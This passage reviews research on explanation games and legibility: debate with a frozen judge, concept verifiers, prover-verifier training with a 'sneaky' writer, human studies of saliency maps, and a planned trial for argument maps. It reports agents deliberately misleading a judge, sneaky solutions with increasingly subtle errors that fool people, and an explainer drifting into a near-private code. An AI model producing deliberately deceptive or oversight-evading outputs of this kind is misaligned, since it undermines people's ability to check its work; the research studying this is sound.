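| Data | Completeness, pixels (%) | Soundness, pixels (%) | Completeness, concepts (%) | Soundness, concepts (%) | Linear judge of concepts, accuracy (%) |
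|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.59 | 99.99 | 98.92 | 100.00 | 95.44 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.61 | 99.88 | 97.89 | 100.00 | 89.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.27 | 96.31 | 83.32 | 99.99 | 75.42 |
| ImageNet | 35.06 | 99.65 | 67.04 | 99.94 | 68.59 |
| COCOLogic | 42.57 | 97.70 | 75.42 | 97.87 | 58.84 |

The pixel version on CIFAR-100 shows why soundness means little on its own. A judge that always refuses to decide has a soundness of 100%. Using concepts instead of pixels greatly raised completeness on photographs, but much of that gain must be due to CLIP, which had already learned to recognise a huge range of things. The comparison with the linear judge on photographs is also imperfect, because that judge received a sparser version of the concept scores.

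Turan and colleagues extend the precision bound to many classes by comparing each class with all the others combined. They acknowledge that κ and α can't generally be estimated from data, and treat the theory as motivation rather than something their experiments measure. The extension makes high precision easier to reach. With 1,000 equally common classes, nearly every picture belongs to the combined group, so even an uninformative feature has an average precision of about 0.998.

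An experiment on CLEVR-Hans3 tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. In the training pictures, irrelevant attributes such as the colour grey went along with particular classes, and in the test pictures they didn't. When all the training pictures contained the shortcut, the Neural Concept Verifier got 94.2% of the test pictures right, and a nonlinear judge trained on the same concepts without the game got 95.0%. When 1% of the training pictures were free of the shortcut, the results were 97.1% and 94.8%. This fits the theory, because a shortcut that always holds in the training data is informative there, and the deceiver can use it to mislead the judge only once at least a few training pictures contradict it.

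On a CLEVR-Hans example, the selected concepts recovered the rule for the class, a small cube and a small metal sphere. These concepts are much easier to read than the blurred masks of the pixel version. The explanations for photographs are less convincing. The published example for coffee mugs shows the five concepts that the helper chose most often across 32 pictures, but the judge receives 32 concepts for every picture. It also receives a number for each concept, which may convey more than the concept's name suggests. Although the names make the evidence look readable, a reader still needs to know how the judge uses all 32 concepts.

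### The pixel game with a stronger test

A replication in August 2026 tested whether the opponent was responsible for the success of Irving and colleagues' game. The judge saw four of the 36 cells in each picture. The pictures came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from altered versions of each in which the average picture and the correlations between pixels no longer distinguished the classes.

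The replication compared debate with a lone selector, which names a class and reveals the four cells that best support it. In the debates with a frozen judge, one agent names a class and the other chooses half of the cells to lower that class's probability. The agents needed no training because a computer could work through every possible game. The experimenters could also weaken the agents by making them choose at random among their best options. At the weakest setting, the cells are completely random, and the agent names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible selections.

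The table gives results for a frozen judge trained on random cells. The first column is the judge's accuracy, and the others show how often the agent named the right class.

| Pictures | Judge, one random selection (%) | Weakest agent (%) | Lone selector at full strength (%) | Four-turn debate at full strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, altered | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
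| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, altered | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the lone selector optimised harder, its accuracy at naming the right class fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points, because it found rare combinations of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. Accuracy under debate stayed roughly flat, so the opponent protected the judge. But with both agents equally strong, debate never beat the weakest agent by more than 2.9 points. Debate looks much better when compared with one random selection, as in the 2018 experiment, than with an average over many. The opponent seems mainly to have prevented overoptimisation rather than uncovered better evidence.

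In the replication, the judge then kept training on the selections that each game produced, and debate no longer brought any meaningful gain. When the judge could see which class the agent had named, accuracy on MNIST digits was 94.4% with the lone selector and 94.1% with the best debate. On the altered Fashion-MNIST pictures, debate led by at most 0.8 points. These judges were small networks, and random cells already reveal a lot in such pictures, so debate may help more on tasks where random evidence is useless.

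### Are the selected cells reasons?

The trained judge that could see the agent's claim mostly adopted it, and its accuracy matched the agent's almost exactly in every version of the game. The claims were usually right because the judge also trained on the true labels and learned to mark down claims that the cells showed to be false. The judge may therefore barely use the cells when it accepts a claim, but the possibility that it will check them keeps the agent's claims accurate.

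That is a poor basis for reading the four cells as the judge's reasons. The problem is especially clear in a variant of the game in which both agents named a class, possibly the same one, and the judge couldn't see their claims. When the agents agreed, neither had anything to gain from the choice of cells. On MNIST, the first agent named the right class 93.8% of the time, while the judge got only 58.4% right from the cells, about as many as from random ones. The cells behind a correct claim were therefore almost arbitrary.

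The replication also let the agents comment on their evidence by sending one of two symbols with each cell. The symbols had no meaning at the start. The agents used them and the judge responded to them, but accuracy barely changed. In the debates, the first agent's symbols mainly repeated the class it had named, which the judge already knew, and added almost nothing about the true class. Extra material sent with the evidence can therefore affect the judge even when it mainly restates the class an agent has already named.

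Varying the claim and the cells separately shows whether the judge relies on the cells. If the judge gives the same answer when random cells from the picture replace the selected ones, the claim determined the answer. If the answer changes, the selected cells mattered, and it makes sense to ask what they show. An Advocacy Net has no explicit claims, but the brightness of a slot can serve as one.

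### Text that people can check

None of these image experiments measured whether people could check the judge's decision. Kirchner and colleagues measured this in 2024 for written solutions to grade-school maths problems. Their models, from the GPT-4 family, are now several generations old, but the experiment is still instructive because it tested people directly.

A large model writes solutions in one of two roles, and a smaller model judges them. The writer is rewarded for convincing the judge of correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Fitting the role counts for more than being convincing, so a correct solution from the sneaky writer always earns less than an incorrect one, however convincing the correct one is. In each round of training, the judge learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions written in earlier rounds, and then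 the writer learns to persuade the new judge. The researchers had the correct answers to all the problems, so the judge always had reliable labels.

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a writer only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate, which is the problem Fox and Wiens warned about in another setting. Training a writer alongside a small judge and a sneaky writer kept its solutions easier to check. It became more accurate than it was at the start, but less accurate than the writer trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap between the two trained writers a legibility tax.

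Over the course of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The first result is encouraging because no person took part in the training game, yet solutions that a small model could check also became easier for people to check. The second is a warning that the same procedure produces a writer whose errors are increasingly subtle. The small judge gets harder to fool because it trains against these errors, but people don't get that training.

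It's uncertain how much of this carries over to pictures. A reader can check a maths solution line by line and find the false step, but four cells from a picture of a shirt have no steps to check. The small judge and the people had also both learned from human writing, whereas a small image network may rely on specks that no person would notice.

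## Testing whether people can use the explanation

Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, according to a count that *Keeping Parts Honest* cites. A deletion curve can show that a heat map matches the network, but not that anyone can read it. Recent experiments suggest that many people can't read these maps.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or dip (class B), and a heat map highlighted its location. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so people needed the map to find the right place. After practising on 20 curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. The researchers had designed the rule, so they could make the highlighting correct or shift it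 by a known amount.

With fully correct maps, people correctly predicted 69.0% of the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. When the highlighting overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% and 55%, they correctly predicted 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, respectively. The experiment couldn't establish whether the drop from 100% to 85% overlap mattered. Of the 51 people given fully correct maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many of the others did little better than guess. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. A faithful map was of little use to about half its readers, perhaps because it showed them where to look without explaining what to look for.

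The same experiment shows that a bad explanation can mislead people. In the group with the least accurate maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance.

### Tasks with a right answer

Many studies only ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether they trusted the classification. Ratings like these measure plausibility, as did the radiologists' ranking of chest X-ray selections. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the maps were fully correct, but mostly near zero when they were not, so the ratings were least informative for the maps that most needed checking.

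Measuring legibility requires a task that people can get wrong. The most direct one is forward simulation, in which people predict the network's verdict. The right answer is the verdict the network actually gave, even if it was wrong, so knowing the true class isn't enough.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that an explanation that merely encoded the verdict would get a perfect score if people could see it during the test. They therefore show explanations during practice and remove them for the test, which measures what people have learned about the network in general. This design can't measure whether people can read the evidence for a particular verdict, so a trial of argument maps has to keep the evidence on screen and deal with encoded verdicts in another way.

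In another task, people judge whether each of the network's verdicts is right or wrong. The results should include both the share of right verdicts they accept and the share of wrong verdicts they reject, because someone who accepts every verdict will seem good at the task if the network is usually right.

People can also look for a planted fault, such as a network's reliance on the snow behind a wolf. *When more precision is worse* (2026) gives little reason for optimism about this task, because its participants didn't seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an AI had based its decisions partly on the background of a scene.

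### Four unnamed explanations of one bird

A pilot study in *Keeping Parts Honest* comes close to testing argument maps, because it showed people explanations for several classes at once. The paper proposes IsoPartFormer, a classifier that processes each part of a bird separately and adds up scores for the parts and for pairs of parts. Its explanations are unusually faithful, as the reported contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing each part, compared with at most 0.34 for competing classifiers.

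Thirty-three people used these explanations, Grad-CAM heat maps and explanations from two other part-based classifiers. In one task, they saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different unnamed species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. In the other, they saw a single explanation and decided whether the network's verdict was right, without being told which species it had chosen. The networks were wrong in about half of the trials. Three of the acceptance rates in the table are calculated from other published rates.

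| Explanation | Picked the true species (%) | Picked the network's verdict (%) | Accepted right verdicts (%) | Rejected wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 | 66.0 | 40.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 38.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3 | 44.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 | 77.6 | 24.0 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

IsoPartFormer did best in the first two columns, but its lead over Grad-CAM in picking the true species could easily be chance (p = 0.81). The second column shows how often participants' choice of the true species matched the verdict, which isn't quite forward simulation because nobody asked them to predict the verdict. With the most faithful explanations, participants were hardly better than guessing at spotting errors, averaging 53.4% over the last two columns, against 64.6% with Grad-CAM. These differences are uncertain, with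 only 99 answers per method in each task, and a larger study is under way.

### Believing wrong verdicts

Both tasks come from *HIVE*, in which Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Participants saw no class names, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds. The table shows the results for bird photographs. For the last two columns, participants saw four explanations and picked the one they thought matched the network's prediction.

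| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts (%) | Accepted wrong verdicts (%) | Found the verdict when it was right (%) | Found the verdict when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | not tested | not tested |

People believed more than half of the wrong verdicts with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, but they had no group without explanations, so some of it may reflect a general tendency to say yes. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes better evidence, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's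 decisions, even wrong ones.

The BagNet result is the most worrying for argument maps. BagNet makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each, and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants only had to find the map with the most red, and they did so for half of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones. The maps determined the verdict completely, but they looked too similar for people to tell which had the highest total. An Advocacy Net has ten pieces of evidence to compare, and its judge uses a much more complicated rule than adding up values.

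*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the numerical values the networks use and departs from how they decide. Colin and colleagues object to HIVE's simplifications. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision nodes, but participants worked through only the last two steps of a decision. Kim and colleagues had found in pilot studies that the full version overwhelmed people, so real explanations may be even harder to use than their results suggest.

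### When explanations helped

Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three pairs of classes. In each of three rounds, people saw five pictures with the network's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on seven new ones. During practice, some groups saw explanations, while a control group saw maps of the visually striking parts of the pictures, made without the network. The table averages the three rounds.

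| What people saw in practice | Wolf or husky (%) | Two leaf families (%) | Kit fox or red fox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with wolves and huskies, where the network relied on the background. None of the six methods tested helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there, and the highlighted regions look alike for the two fox classes. The evidence covers only three pairs of classes, but it fits Baer and colleagues' results, and argument maps would probably have the same trouble with shirts and coats. Faithfulness, measured by deletion, didn't predict which methods helped. The relation was weak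 and, if anything, slightly negative.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. On a mix of ordinary and adversarial ImageNet pictures, people were right 72.4% of the time with only these, 72.6% with Grad-CAM added, and 72.1% with a map that highlighted the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Adding three similar training pictures from the predicted class instead raised accuracy to 76.1%. With dog breeds, such pictures lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

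On ordinary ImageNet photographs alone, people's accuracy rose from 84.8% with confidence scores to as much as 88.8% with a heat map. But people who saw the map made without the classifier also did better, so the gain isn't evidence that anyone was reading the network's reasons.

Two recent studies report clearer benefits. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested networks that detect named concepts and then classify from those. People working with them did better than people working alone or with an uninterpretable AI, but only if they found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily, and changed concepts to see how the prediction responded. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), people could recover answers to questions about documents from the visual explanations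 alone, and could tell right answers from wrong ones. This is an easy case, because highlighted text can contain the answer.

### A machine listener and a human one

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat an explanation as a message. An explainer picks a few words from a text, and a listener who sees only those words tries to recover the classifier's verdict. They measure the communication success rate,

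CSR = (number of texts where the listener's answer matches the classifier's verdict) / (number of texts)

The listener can be a person or a simple machine. In a test on 200 film reviews, people recovered 89.25% of the verdicts when shown the five words with the most attention, and 73.5% when shown the five words ranked highest by gradient.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer together with a machine listener. On film reviews, this explainer passed on an average of only 2.7 words, from which the machine recovered 98.5% of the verdicts and people 96.75%. On the second task, deciding how one sentence relates to another (for instance, whether it contradicts it), the machine recovered 93.5% and people only 58.0%, compared with 72.0% when people saw words chosen by attention. The explainer's word choices had apparently become something close to a private code that the machine could read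 better than people could, even though the researchers had banned uninformative words such as "the" and usually hid the verdict from the explainer during training.

An Advocacy Net's judge is also a machine listener that trained with its advocates, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well people would do. Even if people scored well, tests of faithfulness would still be necessary, because an explainer that sent "wonderful" for every positive verdict would succeed even if the classifier had never used that word.

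### A trial for argument maps

Nobody has reported a test of this kind on an Advocacy Net. Fashion-MNIST would be a good place to start, because ten small pieces of evidence fit on one screen. Fox and Wiens's competing network misclassified about 840 of the 10,000 test pictures, so the test could include plenty of wrong verdicts.

Half of the pictures in the trial should have wrong verdicts. Each question asks for the judge's verdict and offers two class names. If the verdict was wrong, the alternative is the true class, and if it was right, the alternative is the judge's second choice. Someone who simply names the garment in the picture will then score 50%. Participants are randomly assigned to one of three groups:

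1. The first group sees the picture alone.
2. The second sees the picture and all ten pieces of evidence.
3. The third sees the picture and ten pieces made with shuffled maps, meaning the argument maps from another picture.

The pieces carry letters instead of class names, because a label such as "shirt" would encourage people to choose the piece that matches what they already see. Participants also see no probabilities. For each participant, a letter always stands for the same advocate, since the judge also relies on a fixed order. Participants practise on 20 pictures, learning the judge's verdict after each, and then answer 20 new questions.

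The third group serves the same purpose as the maps made without the classifier in the earlier studies. Its members still predict the verdict that the judge reached on the real evidence. The borrowed maps should come equally often from pictures with each of the two verdicts that members choose between, because otherwise the maps might hint at the answer.

The evidence stays on screen, so people could learn to pick the brightest slot and ignore its contents. To test for this, a smaller fourth group can be shown ten plain squares instead, each with the average brightness of the corresponding piece of evidence. If this group does as well as people who see the real evidence, brightness alone is enough to explain the success.

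Two further tasks would test whether people understand more than the verdict. In the first, people predict whether blanking a particular piece would change the verdict, and a single run of the judge shows whether they are right. In the second, they see evidence from a copy of the system trained with a planted fault, such as the bright square on trouser pictures, and say what the judge relies on. They should also see evidence from a normal system, to measure how often they report a fault that isn't there.

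### How many people it needs

Suppose people predict 60% of the verdicts from the picture alone and 70% with the evidence. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = [1.96 · √(2 · 0.65 · 0.35) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4 + 0.7 · 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

independent answers. The 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Detecting a rise of only 5 points, from 60% to 65%, would take about 1,470.

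Twenty answers from one person aren't independent, because some people understand the task and others never do. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

In Baer and colleagues' data, individual scores in the group with fully correct maps had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. Their variance was about 5.25 times what independent answers would give, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22. If scores varied this much in every group, the trial would need about 1,870 answers per group, or 94 people. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points and about 50 people per group, which helps explain why their comparison of 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive.

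People who see the evidence also have to do better than two control groups, and a study is less likely to detect both differences than just one. Planning each comparison for 90% power guarantees at least 80% power to detect both, and takes about 125 people per group. The questions should come from a large pool of pictures, perhaps 200, because if everyone saw the same 20, the result might not hold for other pictures.

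### Legible or only persuasive

The evidence counts as legible if people who see it predict the judge's verdicts better than both the picture-only group and the group with shuffled maps, for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Both comparisons are needed because any extra pictures could make people look harder, and shuffled maps could confuse them. People who see the evidence also have to do better than people who see only the brightness of each piece. Accuracy of 70% may be enough to show that the evidence contains something readable, but not enough for someone who has to rely on it to dispute a verdict, since people would still mispredict three verdicts in ten.

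The evidence is merely persuasive if it makes people more confident, or more willing to accept verdicts, without helping them predict verdicts or spot errors. A trial that used the judge's ordinary mix of verdicts could easily fail to distinguish merely persuasive evidence from useful evidence. Suppose 92% of the verdicts are right, and the evidence raises acceptance of right verdicts from 70% to 80% and of wrong ones from 50% to 60%. People would make the correct decision 76.8% of the time instead of 68.4%, but only because they accepted more verdicts, and they would catch 40% of the judge's mistakes instead of 50%.
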